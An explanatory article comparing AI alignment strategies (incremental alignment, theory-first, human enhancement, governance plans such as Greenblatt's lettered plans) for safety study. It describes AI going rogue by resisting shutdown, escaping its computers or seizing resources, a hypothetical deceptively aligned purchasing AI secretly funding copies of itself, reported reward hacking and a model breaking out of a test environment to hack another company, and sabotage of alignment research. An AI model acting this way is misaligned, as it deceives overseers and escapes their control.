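# Paths to AI alignment: technical work, human enhancement and governance compared

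## What alignment means and what counts as a path to it

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend, including when the system is more capable than they are. Capability makes this hard. People can check a weak system's work and switch it off when something goes wrong, but they may be unable to do either with a system that understands the work better than they do and can foresee the attempt to switch it off. Researchers who worry about this are mostly concerned with superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms the best humans at nearly every intellectual task.

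Some researchers treat alignment as an engineering problem. Others want to make humans more intelligent first, or want governments to stop the development of very capable AI. A treaty or a programme of human biology can count as an answer to a problem about machines because of what researchers are trying to prevent.

### AI takeover and deceptive alignment

The feared outcome is AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control of the future against human wishes. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith says an AI has "gone rogue" when it seeks power in ways that neither its user nor its designer intended. It might resist being shut down, misstate its own abilities, try to escape from the computers it runs on, or acquire money and resources without permission. Power helps with almost any goal, so AI systems with very different goals could all have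 a reason to behave this way, which the field calls instrumental convergence. Carlsmith treats takeover as the extreme case, in which rogue AIs become the dominant actors on the planet.

Carlsmith prefers the phrase "loss of control" because "takeover" suggests a single plot. Many AIs with unrelated aims could go rogue separately, keep competing and trading with one another, and still end up holding all the power between them. The amount of power they would have to seize also varies. At one extreme, an AI escapes from a secure laboratory where nobody was using it for anything. At the other, people have already put AIs in charge of companies, courts and armies, and the AIs then stop obeying. Carlsmith does not count voluntarily handing over power as losing control, but it makes losing control easier. An AI that already does most of a laboratory's computer security work, for example, can sabotage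 that security with little trouble.

In deceptive alignment, an AI behaves as intended because it expects to gain by appearing aligned, so its good behaviour is not reliable evidence of good aims. Suppose a company lets an AI system run its purchasing, and auditors read only its weekday logs. On weekdays, the system buys what the company needs at the best price. On Sundays, it diverts small sums to rent computers where it can run copies of itself. The auditors could read the weekday logs for years without being able to tell this system from an honest one.

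Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher working on the mathematical theory of intelligent agents, describes a version on the scale of a whole society in *AI Alignment Metastrategy* (2023). AI systems go along with human wishes because they know that humans have power over them. People find them useful and gradually hand them the economy, until humans no longer have that power. The AIs' behavior need not change before then. Kosoy adds that a system can mislead its makers without intending to, because it behaves well in the situations they examined while its internal reasoning is very different from what they suppose.

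### Solving the problem, handling it or avoiding it

Carlsmith defines success by two goals. He calls one Safety, which means avoiding a loss of control. The other is Benefits, which means gaining access to the main good things that superintelligent AI could do, such as curing diseases or greatly speeding up science. The goals pull against each other, since the obvious way to get the benefits is to build the very agents that might go rogue. (An agent, here, is an AI that makes plans and acts on them, as opposed to one that only answers questions.)

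Anyone who loses control has failed, whatever else they achieved. Carlsmith then separates three ways of not failing:

- **Solving** the alignment problem means building superintelligent agents, keeping control, and becoming able to draw safely on the agents' main useful abilities.
- **Handling** it means building such agents and keeping control, but without becoming able to use most of what they can do. Their owners might trust them only with mathematics, for instance, or only inside a very restrictive environment.
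- **Avoiding** it means never building superintelligent agents at all.

Carlsmith considers the benefits separately from how people deal with the problem. People who only handle or avoid it might still get most of the benefits in other ways. They could use AI systems with narrow abilities, or large numbers of fast AI agents only somewhat better than humans. They could also enhance human thinking, which for Carlsmith includes biological changes, devices that connect brains to computers, and detailed computer simulations of human brains. These substitutes may be slower or cost more. He calls safety with the main benefits "victory", however people achieve it, and safety without them "costly non-failure", which he would accept if necessary.

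A path is any course of action meant to end with the alignment problem solved, handled or avoided, so a treaty can be one. A treaty that forbids superintelligence doesn't align any AI system, but it avoids the problem because there is no superintelligent agent to go rogue while the treaty holds. It also forgoes whatever good such agents would have done in that time. Human enhancement doesn't change AI systems either, but it could supply some of those benefits directly and produce people better able to solve the alignment problem later. In a companion essay, *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, Carlsmith counts a global pause and enhanced human labour among the intermediate milestones that could make alignment feasible, alongside automated alignment researchers and AI systems whose workings people can inspect.

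Avoidance has to last, though, and Carlsmith doubts that we can take this for granted. The world was already avoiding the problem when he wrote, but the threat remained. People who avoid superintelligence also forgo some benefits that would have kept them safe. He calls these "transition benefits": superintelligent help with designing the next generation of AI safely, getting rival governments and companies to coordinate, and deciding what to do next. Without superintelligence, people still have to do all of this with other kinds of help.

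A solution in Carlsmith's sense may not last either, because he deliberately sets a low bar. A solution need not give the AI perfect motives or secure control for good, and it need not enable the same developers to safely build still more capable systems or keep pace with a reckless competitor. One developer could therefore solve the problem while another's rogue AI was already loose, or while holding too small a share of the world's power to do anything about it. Someone would still have to deal with other developers' AI. Kosoy uses the term "AI defence system" for anything that lastingly prevents or neutralises unaligned AI, by technical or institutional means.

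Carlsmith still focuses on solving the problem because he thinks developers may well build superintelligent agents quite soon, even if avoiding them would have been wiser, and he wants people to be ready.

### Strategies and metastrategies

Kosoy distinguishes between an alignment strategy and a metastrategy. An alignment strategy is a general approach to the technical problem. Examples are value learning, in which the AI works out what people value from what they do and say and then pursues it, and delegating alignment research to AI systems. A metastrategy is the overall way of reaching a technical solution in time, including what to work on first, what to hold back and who should do the work. Two people can therefore agree about how an aligned AI should work but disagree about what anyone should do this year.

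Two teams can share a strategy, such as value learning, but disagree about metastrategy. One might try value learning on each new AI model as it comes out and repair whatever fails, while the other refuses to build anything powerful until it has a mathematical account of when value learning works. Someone can also have a metastrategy and no strategy, for example by proposing to raise human intelligence and let the enhanced humans choose the technical approach. Kosoy concedes that the distinction is partly arbitrary, since there are many levels of detail between a general direction and a finished design.

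The paths researchers argue about are metastrategies. Kosoy distinguishes four, two of them technical, and they fall into three families. On technical paths, researchers try to build trustworthy AI, either by aligning each new system before taking the next step in capability or by completing a theory of agents first. Enhancement paths raise human intelligence first and leave alignment to the enhanced humans. Governance paths use law and international agreement to slow, halt or forbid dangerous AI development.

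### Why time matters to all of them

Kosoy's definition of a metastrategy rightly includes timeliness. A correct theory of alignment is no use if it arrives after an AI takeover. A treaty against superintelligence has to come into force before anyone builds it, and an enhancement programme that takes twenty years can help only if AI development leaves that much time. So the merits of every path depend partly on how fast AI is advancing.

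The best-known measurement comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems. It measures the difficulty of a task by how long a skilled human takes to do it. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to complete tasks as quickly as they can. It then runs an AI system six times on each task and fits a curve showing how the system's chance of success falls as the human completion time rises. The system's time horizon is the human completion time at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success.

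In March 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) put the time horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then one of the best models, at around 50 minutes. Horizons in METR's original plot doubled every four months, or grew eightfold in a year, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. For a November 2026 update, METR added tasks that would take humans far longer and found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially and getting harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

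A horizon of two hours refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the AI works. AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The horizon also does not mean that the AI can do half of everything a person could do in that time. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks that took a human between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are those of people new to the task, who are slower than people who already know the project. Most of METR's tasks have also been self-contained, with results that a computer can score, unlike most jobs.

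The doubling time is more reliable than the horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. The blogger could not test whether METR had given its harder tasks to more capable people, which might also change the doubling time.

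People disagree more about what this growth means for work that no computer can score. METR has begun to test such work, and Newsroom America describes a trial in which models had to design new tests for AI systems. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, although they rated newer models "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with what OpenAI and Google had published about AI use inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

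Researchers disagree about how soon superintelligence will come. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is among those who expect it earliest. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) write in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that all of the group's forecasters now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers and rely on AI than keep the best humans and have no AI. A few months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, the member who expected this soonest, had put the chance of it happening before 2029 at 50%. The forecasters changed their views because of a separate METR estimate that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was making progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. If they are right, any path that needs five years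 to produce results depends on somebody slowing AI development first.

In *Updates from METR report*, Tom Davidson (2026) treats the step from a superhuman AI researcher to a superintelligence as a separate question. Because of the same METR estimate, he now expects AI to fully automate AI research sooner than he had thought. The estimate changed his view less on whether progress would then accelerate all the way to superintelligence, because experiments need computing power as well as researchers. The doubling of Anthropic's pace shows that a shortage of computing power has not held progress back so far, but Davidson thinks it still could later.

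## Why researchers distinguish several paths, and how they classify them

Researchers have no agreed list of paths to alignment. Some classify the paths by the order in which people do the work, others by the kind of AI they end up with, and others by how much governments and companies will give up for safety. As a result, one list can group two proposals that another separates.

### By the order of the work

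Kosoy's four metastrategies differ in what people do first and what they hold back in the meantime. *AI Alignment Metastrategy* sets out three of them as step-by-step procedures and the fourth as a single aim:

- **Conservative** (the theory-first path). Stop as much outside work on AI capability as possible. Develop the mathematics of intelligent agents until it supports a design that deserves high confidence, leaving results that would directly help capability until as late as possible. Test the theory in ways that would do little harm if it were wrong, and go back to the mathematics when a test fails. Make the tests gradually more ambitious until an AI defence system is ready.
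- **Incrementalist** (the incremental path). Find an advance in capability by any means, including trial and error. Align the new system, check the result with experiments and with tools for inspecting the model's internal workings, and try again if the check fails. Deploy an AI defence system if current capabilities allow it, then look for the next advance.
- **Transhumanist** (the enhancement path). Stop as much AI work as possible, develop technology that substantially raises human intelligence, and leave the rest to the people who benefit from it.
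- **Butlerian** (the far end of the governance path). Postpone transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did, indefinitely. The name recalls the revolt against thinking machines in Frank Herbert's *Dune* novels.

The conservative and incrementalist metastrategies involve mostly the same activities in opposite orders. Kosoy, who favours the conservative one, places most of the four metastrategies on a continuum according to how much AI research their supporters hope to stop and for how long, with the butlerian one at the extreme.

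Some paths also combine well. Kosoy suggests pursuing mathematical theory and human enhancement in parallel, because enhancement does not advance AI capability. The incremental path is harder to combine with the others, because following it produces the capability that supporters of the other paths want held back.

### By the kind of AI people end up with

In 2019 the researcher Wei Dai approached the matter from the other end and asked what AI safety work was supposed to lead to. Wei Dai had heard five "success stories" over the years:

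- A **sovereign singleton** is an autonomous superintelligence that takes over the world and runs it according to human values.
- A **pivotal tool** is an AI that people use for one limited but decisive act, such as preventing anyone from building a hostile superintelligence. It then stops and waits for instructions.
- A **corrigible contender** has no long-term preferences of its own. It acts on the wishes of its users and competes on their behalf with other AIs, some of which may be unaligned. ("Corrigible" means open to correction.)
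- An **interim quality-of-life improver** is a fairly safe, limited AI that cures diseases and solves technical problems while the world's powers hold back anything stronger.
- A **research assistant** helps a project that is already ahead to extend its lead, and so prepares the way for one of the other outcomes.

Wei Dai then compared what each story demands:

| Success story | Autonomy of the AI | Difficulty of making it safe | Reliance on human safety | Capability lead needed | Strong global coordination |
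|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereign singleton | High | Very high | Low | High | Not assumed |
| Pivotal tool | Low | Medium | High | High | Not assumed |
| Corrigible contender | Medium | High | High | None | Not assumed |
| Interim quality-of-life improver | Low | Low | Medium | None | Assumed |
| Research assistant | Low | Low | Medium | Low | Not assumed |

"Reliance on human safety", a term that puzzled several readers, means how much the outcome depends on the people in charge having good judgement and keeping it. An obedient AI might give its owners power faster than their moral development can keep up, or might talk them into something terrible while sincerely trying to help. One critic wanted the pivotal tool rated low on this, assuming that competent and careful people would be using it. Wei Dai replied that the outcome still depends on the users' judgement, even if careful users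 are less likely to misjudge.

None of the five paths in the table is easy on every criterion. The sovereign singleton relies least on human judgement but is the hardest to engineer. The quality-of-life improver is comparatively easy to make safe and needs no lead over competitors, but it is the only path that assumes strong global coordination. The corrigible contender needs neither a lead nor such coordination, but it is the only path whose developers cannot give up any capability for safety, because it has to compete with AIs built without safety measures.

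### By political will and lead time

A third kind of list is based on politics. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) ranks plans by the political will they require and by the resulting lead time, which is the extra time a developer or government gains for safety work before others catch up. Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. He also co-wrote the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) with five others. This detailed scenario recommends Plan A to the US government and contrasts it with four alternatives. *AI 2040* keeps the letters from the 2025 list, changes some of their meanings and adds Plan S. The short names in the table's last column come from Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026).

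| Plan | Who acts, in Greenblatt's 2025 version | Lead time | The plan in *AI 2040* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Many governments, cooperating closely | About 10 years | Coordinated slowdown: a deal with China |
| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years | Fight China: sabotage rival projects to gain time |
| C | The leading AI company | 2 to 9 months | Burn the Lead: spend the company's lead on safety |
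| D | A small team inside a company, with limited compute | Almost none | Race to superintelligence |
| E | Almost nobody | None | Not one of the five |
| S | Not in this version | – | Shut It All Down |

Greenblatt put the risk of AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E, but he concluded that most effort should go into improving Plans C and D, where the staff and leaders of AI companies matter most. Under both plans, people do what safety work they can and then hand the rest to AI systems they have some reason to trust. The handover is quick and possibly "janky" under Plan C, and at best "plausibly safe" under Plan D.

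The boundaries between the plans are partly a matter of degree. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a consultancy's guide to the scenario and its supplements, describes an intermediate "C+", in which domestic regulation provides the extra time, so it does not depend on the company's own restraint. A race in which developers devote less than 1% of their resources to safety counts as Plan E rather than Plan D.

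Greenblatt's lettered plans also differ from Kosoy's categories in that they are partly courses of action and partly circumstances that people may find themselves in. A researcher can choose to work on mathematics or on testing new models, but not to live in a world where the US and China have agreed to slow down. Someone who hopes for Plan A therefore has good reason to prepare for Plan D too.

### Why people work on more than one path

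The argument for pursuing several paths has three premises. The first is that the difficulty of alignment is uncertain. In 80,000 Hours' interview *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo called the effort required a "big unknown". He thinks a few months would probably be too short, and even a decade probably would be if only humans did the research. But he finds it plausible that a billion trustworthy AI researchers, each as able as a human and thinking a hundred times faster, could finish in a few years.

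People who have studied the question together still disagree about the risk. Six people who jointly wrote up Plan C in *AI 2040* gave different estimates of the chance that misaligned AI would take over under that plan, Hamamoto reports. Larsen and Kokotajlo put it at roughly 70%, Lifland and Dean at about half, Halstead at about a third and Greenblatt at about 20%. Jan Leike, who used to co-lead OpenAI's team for aligning superintelligence, gave a probability of doom of anywhere from 10% to 90%, according to *ASI Safety*, an online textbook chapter. These figures are estimates rather than measurements, and their spread is a reason not to stake everything on alignment being easy or on its being hopeless.

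The next premise is that any single plan needs many things to be true at once. Michael Dickens, in *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* (2026), takes the plan that Google published in April 2025 for keeping its future AI systems safe. He considers it the best from any leading AI company, and finds that it depends on at least eight conditions:

1. AI capabilities improve at a fairly predictable pace, with no unexpectedly large jumps.
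2. Once stronger capabilities appear, there is enough time to work out how to deal with them.
3. Google, or somebody else, can tell what level of capability is dangerous.
4. Tests can bring out dangerous capabilities where they exist.
5. Google can align the AI that will help with alignment research, or can easily spot that it is misaligned, or can use it safely without aligning it.
6. Google will in future spend enough compute on alignment research, even when other uses pay better.
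7. An AI capable enough to solve alignment is not already a threat to human existence.
8. Alignment is a problem that a strong AI can solve without being superintelligent.

Dickens doubts some of these conditions more than others. On the last, he suggests people might need to make moral progress before they could specify how an AI ought to behave, and an unaligned AI might not help with that. The fifth condition is the most robust, because it offers three alternatives and only one has to hold. Dickens thinks the plan also has other conditions, which he omits for brevity.

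The argument also assumes that different plans depend on different conditions. A sudden jump in capability would upset Google's plan, whereas a treaty that had already stopped large training runs might prevent the jump. But the treaty would need rival governments to agree and keep agreeing, which Google's plan does not require. In Wei Dai's table, the pivotal tool needs a large lead but no global coordination, while the quality-of-life improver needs coordination but no lead. If nobody knows which conditions will hold, working on several plans improves the chance that one will fit. Dickens calls a single chain of steps "depth-first" and a set of plans that serve as backups for one another "breadth-first".

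### The arithmetic of many conditions

A plan can be more likely to fail than to work even when each of its parts looks sound. Suppose a plan depends on eight independent conditions, each with a 90% chance of holding. The plan works with probability 0.9⁸, or about 43%. If each condition has a 99% chance, the plan works 92% of the time, and if each has an 80% chance, only 17% of the time. These probabilities are invented for illustration, and nobody has measured the real ones.

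If people pursue three such plans that fail independently of one another, each has about a 57% chance of failing, so the chance that all three fail is about 0.57³, or 18.5%. The chance that at least one works is just under 82%, almost twice the chance for any one of them.

Real plans share some causes of failure. Suppose that a shared cause defeats all three plans 30% of the time, and that each plan still has a 43% chance overall. Each must then succeed about 61.4% of the time in the other cases (0.43 ÷ 0.7). The chance that at least one works is 0.7 × (1 − 0.386³), or about 66%. Adding more plans with the same weakness can never raise this chance above 70%.

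One possible shared cause of failure is that nobody can slow AI development. Kosoy's conservative and transhumanist procedures both begin by stopping other AI work as far as possible, and a treaty against superintelligence has the same aim, so all three would be less likely to succeed. A portfolio of mathematics, human enhancement and diplomacy is therefore less diverse than it looks, and adding a plan that could work without a slowdown would diversify it more than adding another that needs one.

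The 82% also depends on people surviving the plans that fail. If one plan's failure is fatal and the other plans cannot prevent it, the overall chance of success is at most that plan's 43%.

Within a single plan, success can be more likely if the conditions tend to hold or fail together. Two of Google's conditions, that someone can tell what level of capability is dangerous and that tests can reveal it, are probably linked in this way to some extent. If each of the eight conditions held 90% of the time, the plan would work 90% of the time if they always failed together, but only 20% of the time if no two ever did. Dickens acknowledges in a footnote that the plan's chance of success is the joint probability of its conditions, and that the number of conditions is only a rough guide to it.

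*A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction* argues against thinking in terms of a plan, which suggests that people will fail by default unless they reach several goals they would otherwise miss, as when starting a company. It argues that there is a fair chance of avoiding takeover even if the effort hardly grows, and so offers a "playbook" of things that would help. On this view, some of the eight conditions improve the odds without being necessary, so multiplying the probabilities of all eight makes the outlook seem worse than it is. Dickens's flowchart of plans allows for this by using separate symbols for necessary conditions and merely helpful ones.

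Detailed scenarios cause a similar confusion. Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn, whose first reaction to Plan A was that "too many low probability things have to go right". Hobbhahn then decided that he had been blaming the plan for the difficulty of the problem. Mowshowitz adds that whatever happens will also include many unlikely events. Any one detailed story is improbable, so the useful number is the chance that some version of the plan succeeds. Mowshowitz also quotes Greenblatt, who defends Plan A on the grounds that a partial or badly executed version would still do some good.

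To get breadth, Dickens would put most of the effort into alternatives at the top level, since the first few branches cover most of the probability and further branching soon becomes unmanageable. He sees a little breadth in Google's plan, which has one set of measures to keep a model from pursuing misaligned goals and another to limit the harm if it does. The broadest plan he knows of is a report by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher that considers four possible futures and how each might end well. They prefer building an "off switch", the technical and legal means to halt AI development on demand, and then using it. By Dickens's reading, that route depends on the fewest conditions and has several ways of succeeding.

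Larsen (2026), in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, wants more detail as well as more alternatives. He complains that nobody has publicly worked through the rival plans as concrete scenarios in nearly as much depth as Plan A, which makes their difficulties hard to see. The AI Futures Project calls this exercise "scenario scrutiny", which means trying to write a detailed, plausible story in which a policy succeeds and noticing where you get stuck. Finding flaws this way complements a flowchart like Dickens's, which helps people see which alternatives are missing.

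### Proposals that fit more than one category

Four kinds of proposal are hard to place on these lists. Deciding where they belong brings out what they depend on.

Whole brain emulation is a computer simulation of a particular brain, detailed enough to think as that brain does. An emulated researcher starts out with a human being's values, which is a reason to classify emulation as human enhancement. But the researcher is also software, which other people might copy, speed up or edit, and which a treaty limiting large AI computations could forbid. One proposed use of a pivotal tool is to upload fifty safety researchers and run them at a thousand times normal speed. That proposal requires somebody to build and align a very capable AI first, with all the difficulties that involves. Emulation belongs with enhancement only if people can achieve it without such an AI.

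AI tools that sharpen human thinking raise a similar question. In "cyborgism", people learn to steer base models, language models not yet trained on human feedback. These models can be very creative but do not pursue goals, so the human supplies the direction. *ASI Safety* compares the skill required to driving a Formula One car and classifies cyborgism as automation of alignment research, although it could equally be classified as human enhancement. But Kosoy was willing to combine enhancement with theory because enhancement does not advance AI capability. Cyborgism lacks that advantage because it improves mainly when the models do, so it is closer to the incremental path.

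AI-assisted alignment research is part of nearly every plan. It is the core of Google's plan, and the developers in Greenblatt's Plans C and D hope to do it in the little time they have. Kokotajlo, speaking to 80,000 Hours, made it central to Plan A too, in which large numbers of AI researchers would work on alignment during a long pause. The activity is the same in each case, but the time available ranges from a few months to many years. Kosoy therefore counts it as a strategy, not a metastrategy. Wei Dai gave the research assistant its own row but saw it as a step towards the other outcomes.

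Sabotage is the hardest of the four to classify. The governance path relies on law and international agreement, and a government that wrecks a rival's data centres uses neither. In the *AI 2040* version of Plan B, sabotage is a form of coercion that the US uses against Chinese projects to lengthen its own lead. Plan A also includes destruction, but as a way of enforcing a treaty under which each side accepts that the other could destroy its newer computing hardware if the agreement collapsed. Both fit easily into Greenblatt's scheme because they buy time, and in Kosoy's terms both could contribute to an AI defence system.

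### Separate questions in one category

Readers of Kosoy's essay objected to the categories. One commenter thought that the conservative metastrategy combined two separate decisions, to take longer and to rely on mathematics, since a slow, careful project could instead draw on machine learning, computer science and psychology, which use mathematics but seldom depend on rigorous proof. The commenter saw no evidence that a precise mathematical notion of agency would help anyone get a working AI to do what people like, and suspected the field of "physics envy".

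Another commenter listed about ten research programmes that could not be placed in any of the four categories without losing something important. The commenter argued that the scheme lacks a dimension running from technical strategy through organisational strategy to politics, and wished that Kosoy had criticised the conservative metastrategy as thoroughly as the other three.

Kosoy's pairing of slowness with mathematics has some merit, because a mathematical theory would take years and hardly anyone proposes to rely on mathematics and hurry. But a plan can also be slow without relying on mathematics. In the Plan A scenario, developers raise capability in stages and test and align their systems as they go, much as an incrementalist would, but they do it slowly under an international agreement. Such a plan fits on Kosoy's continuum, but none of the four procedures describes it.

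Greenblatt's letters supply the political dimension that the commenter missed, but they cover method less fully. A ten-year lead could be used to prove theorems or to run experiments on successive models. A proposal is clearer when its author gives both the order of the technical work and the political will it needs. *ASI Safety* gives the example of agendas for AI that is safe by design, including Kosoy's own theoretical programme. These agendas accept a high "alignment tax", the extra cost or lost performance of making a system safe. The textbook concludes that they also need international cooperation, because competitors who avoided the tax would pull ahead.

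### Resilience as an alternative starting point

These classifications all focus on the AI itself and on who builds it, when and how. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) start instead with the society that has to live with AI. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which announces a new research organisation called STABL, they argue for a broad set of defences, of which alignment is only one. They consider resilience, roughly a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, the most neglected of these and write that it "must become central". They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want protection that does not depend on every developer having aligned its model or on keeping models out of the wrong hands.

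Kapoor and colleagues classify people on a chart with two axes, which measure how seriously they take AI's power to transform society and how seriously they take the bottlenecks between a new capability and its effects, such as regulation and the habits of organisations. Many heads of AI companies score high on the first and low on the second. Kapoor and colleagues argue that some of the industry's fiercest critics do too, because they see slowing capability as the main way to keep people safe. An incrementalist at an AI company and a campaigner for Plan S can therefore share a quadrant, though they are at opposite ends of Greenblatt's scale. People who treat existing institutions as fixed and expect technology to fit around them are in the opposite quadrant. Kapoor and colleagues place themselves among those who take both seriously. In medicine, they accept that clinical trials may delay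 AI-designed drugs, and ask how to make the trials faster.

Kapoor and colleagues base their case partly on what they see as a "growing chasm" between AI's abilities on tasks with checkable results and on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. If that gap persists, AI is less likely to accelerate its own development very suddenly, and institutions have longer to adapt. Kapoor and colleagues still expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and plan to repeat the test with newer models.

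The position grew out of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which compared AI to electricity and the internet and objected to treating it as a separate species. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) replies that the essay is popular mostly because people would like it to be true. Even if that explains its popularity, it doesn't show that the essay is wrong.

Kokotajlo raises a more serious difficulty. His interviewer at 80,000 Hours asked why companies could not learn from each mishap, such as a recent one in which an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and hacked another company in search of an answer key. He replied that deceptive alignment could hide the failures he fears most until it is too late. Societies usually become resilient by noticing damage and repairing the weakness that allowed it. That can work for cyberattacks or lost jobs, but it works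 badly when nobody notices the failure in time.

A defender of resilience could answer that a deceptive AI still has to act through banks, laboratories and armies, and that well-run institutions would not hand over so much control so fast. How reassuring this is depends on how much a superintelligence could do despite such obstacles. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, whom Mowshowitz quotes, sees an "epistemic chasm" between people who think superintelligence implies near-omnipotence and people like himself who don't. For those who agree with Lee, resilience could reasonably be the main defence. Those who disagree can still welcome it, since stronger institutions do not hinder any other path, but they would not expect it to contain a superintelligence that had already gone rogue.

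## Aligning AI systems step by step as they become more capable

Companies that build the most capable AI systems mostly present the incremental path as their safety plan. They gain a capability, align the new system, validate the result, fix whatever fails, and repeat the process with a stronger system. In Carlsmith's terms, a developer has to keep its capability frontier within its safety range. The frontier is the most powerful AI it has built or deployed so far, and the safety range extends to the most powerful AI it could build or deploy safely.

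Aligning AI systems step by step requires safety progress to widen the range of capabilities developers can handle safely, risk evaluation to find where that range ends, and enough restraint to stop there. Carlsmith compares developers to explorers in a dark cave with patches of slime that release poison gas when touched. The explorers have a heat lamp that melts the slime safely (safety progress) but only a weak flashlight to find it (risk evaluation), and sometimes they have to stand still until they have cleared the way (restraint).

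The argument for aligning AI systems step by step has four premises. The first is that powerful AI may come soon and from methods like today's, so a rough safety technique that fits those methods is worth more than a rigorous one that arrives too late. The second is that each new system is similar enough to the last for developers to apply what they have learned. The third is that when alignment fails, developers find out before the harm is irreversible. The fourth is that systems aligned early can help align later ones, so nobody has to know today how to align a superintelligence. If the first premise is false, developers have only moved faster than they needed to. If any of the others is false, developers who follow this path could build the AI that takes over.

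### Google DeepMind's plan

The plan that Google DeepMind published in April 2025 covers AI that performs as well as the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. It leaves superintelligence for later. Dickens counted at least eight conditions that have to hold for this plan to work. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, state five assumptions of their own ("AGI" is artificial general intelligence):

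1. **The current paradigm continues.** More compute, more data and better algorithms for learning and search will keep making AI more capable.
2. **There is no human ceiling.** AI will not stop improving at human level, so human overseers will need help from AI to judge its work.
3. **Timelines are uncertain.** Very capable AI could plausibly exist by 2030. The plan therefore favours "anytime" measures, which developers could quickly add to their present training methods.
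4. **Progress may accelerate.** AI systems that do research could help build better AI systems, leaving people little time to react.
5. **Progress is approximately continuous.** General capabilities will not leap far ahead of the compute and research effort that produce them, so developers can test their methods as they go.

Some of these assumptions matter more than others. If progress within the current paradigm stalls, most of the danger recedes. But if another paradigm replaces it, Shah and colleagues say they would have to "fundamentally reconsider" their approach.

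Developers' first line of defence is to train a model that pursues the intended goal. This requires someone to tell good outputs from bad ones, which is hard when the model has knowledge its overseers lack. In "amplified oversight", AI systems help with the judging. For example, two copies of a model might point out flaws in each other's answers, so that a human judge only has to understand the flaws rather than find them. Ideally, the verdict would be as good as that of a human who understood all the AI's reasons and could reflect on them without limit. A model trained on perfect verdicts may still behave badly in situations unlike those in its training, so developers also search for cases where it fails and train on them. Their second line of defence is to use safeguards that monitor a possibly misaligned model and restrict what it can do.

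### Anthropic's "bumpers"

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) takes its name from the barriers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter. The proposal is for early AGI systems, roughly as able as human experts in some important fields. It starts from the view that nobody will understand alignment well enough in time to predict whether a given attempt will work. Developers should therefore concentrate on catching failures:

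1. Train a model to be helpful, harmless and honest with existing methods.
2. Audit it at several points in training, using many methods in parallel. Auditors might inspect its internal representations or prompt it to speak outside its usual role as an assistant.
3. When a warning sign appears, look for the cause in the training data, the logs and earlier versions of the model.
4. Rewind the training as far as necessary, change whatever seems to have caused the fault, and try again.
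5. Repeat until the warning signs stop. If attempts keep failing in the same way, change plans.
6. Release the model gradually, keep monitoring it, and return to step 3 if new signs appear.

Anthropic gives a small example from its own work. When it tested partly trained versions of Claude 3.7, it found reward hacking on programming tasks, meaning the model scored well without doing the tasks properly. Changes to the training partly fixed this.

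The plan assumes that the warning signs will stop after a reasonably small number of rounds, and that a model which no longer shows any is very likely aligned. The second assumption becomes weaker as the rounds add up, because a long run of failures suggests that most training attempts produce misaligned models, which makes the model that finally passes harder to trust. Suppose, with invented numbers, that auditors detect 95% of misaligned models and never reject an aligned one. If half of training attempts produce a misaligned model, fewer than 5% of the models that pass are misaligned, and developers need about two attempts on average. If 99% of attempts produce a misaligned model, 83% of the models that pass are misaligned, and developers need about seventeen attempts.

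Repeated repairs can also make the audits less effective, because developers may end up selecting for faults their tests miss. Anthropic thinks a developer with excellent versions of all the proposed tests could plausibly go through thousands of rounds of auditing and repair without much harm, but with only two or three tests, a handful of rounds could be too many.

### Handing alignment research to AI

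Both plans eventually rely on automated alignment research, in which AI systems do much of the work of aligning their successors. Shah and colleagues expect automated researchers to make human ones obsolete before anyone builds superintelligence. Aligned AI systems would then design the next generation and align it better than humans could. This requires that the first AI researcher be trustworthy, that people be able to check its work, and that companies devote enough compute to safety.

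Safeguards cannot replace trustworthiness when a model helps align its successor. According to Shah and colleagues, an aligned model will "try its best" to align the next one. Safeguards might stop a misaligned model from causing severe harm directly, but they would not make it do good research. It could also sabotage the research, and this might go unnoticed because novel work is hard to verify.

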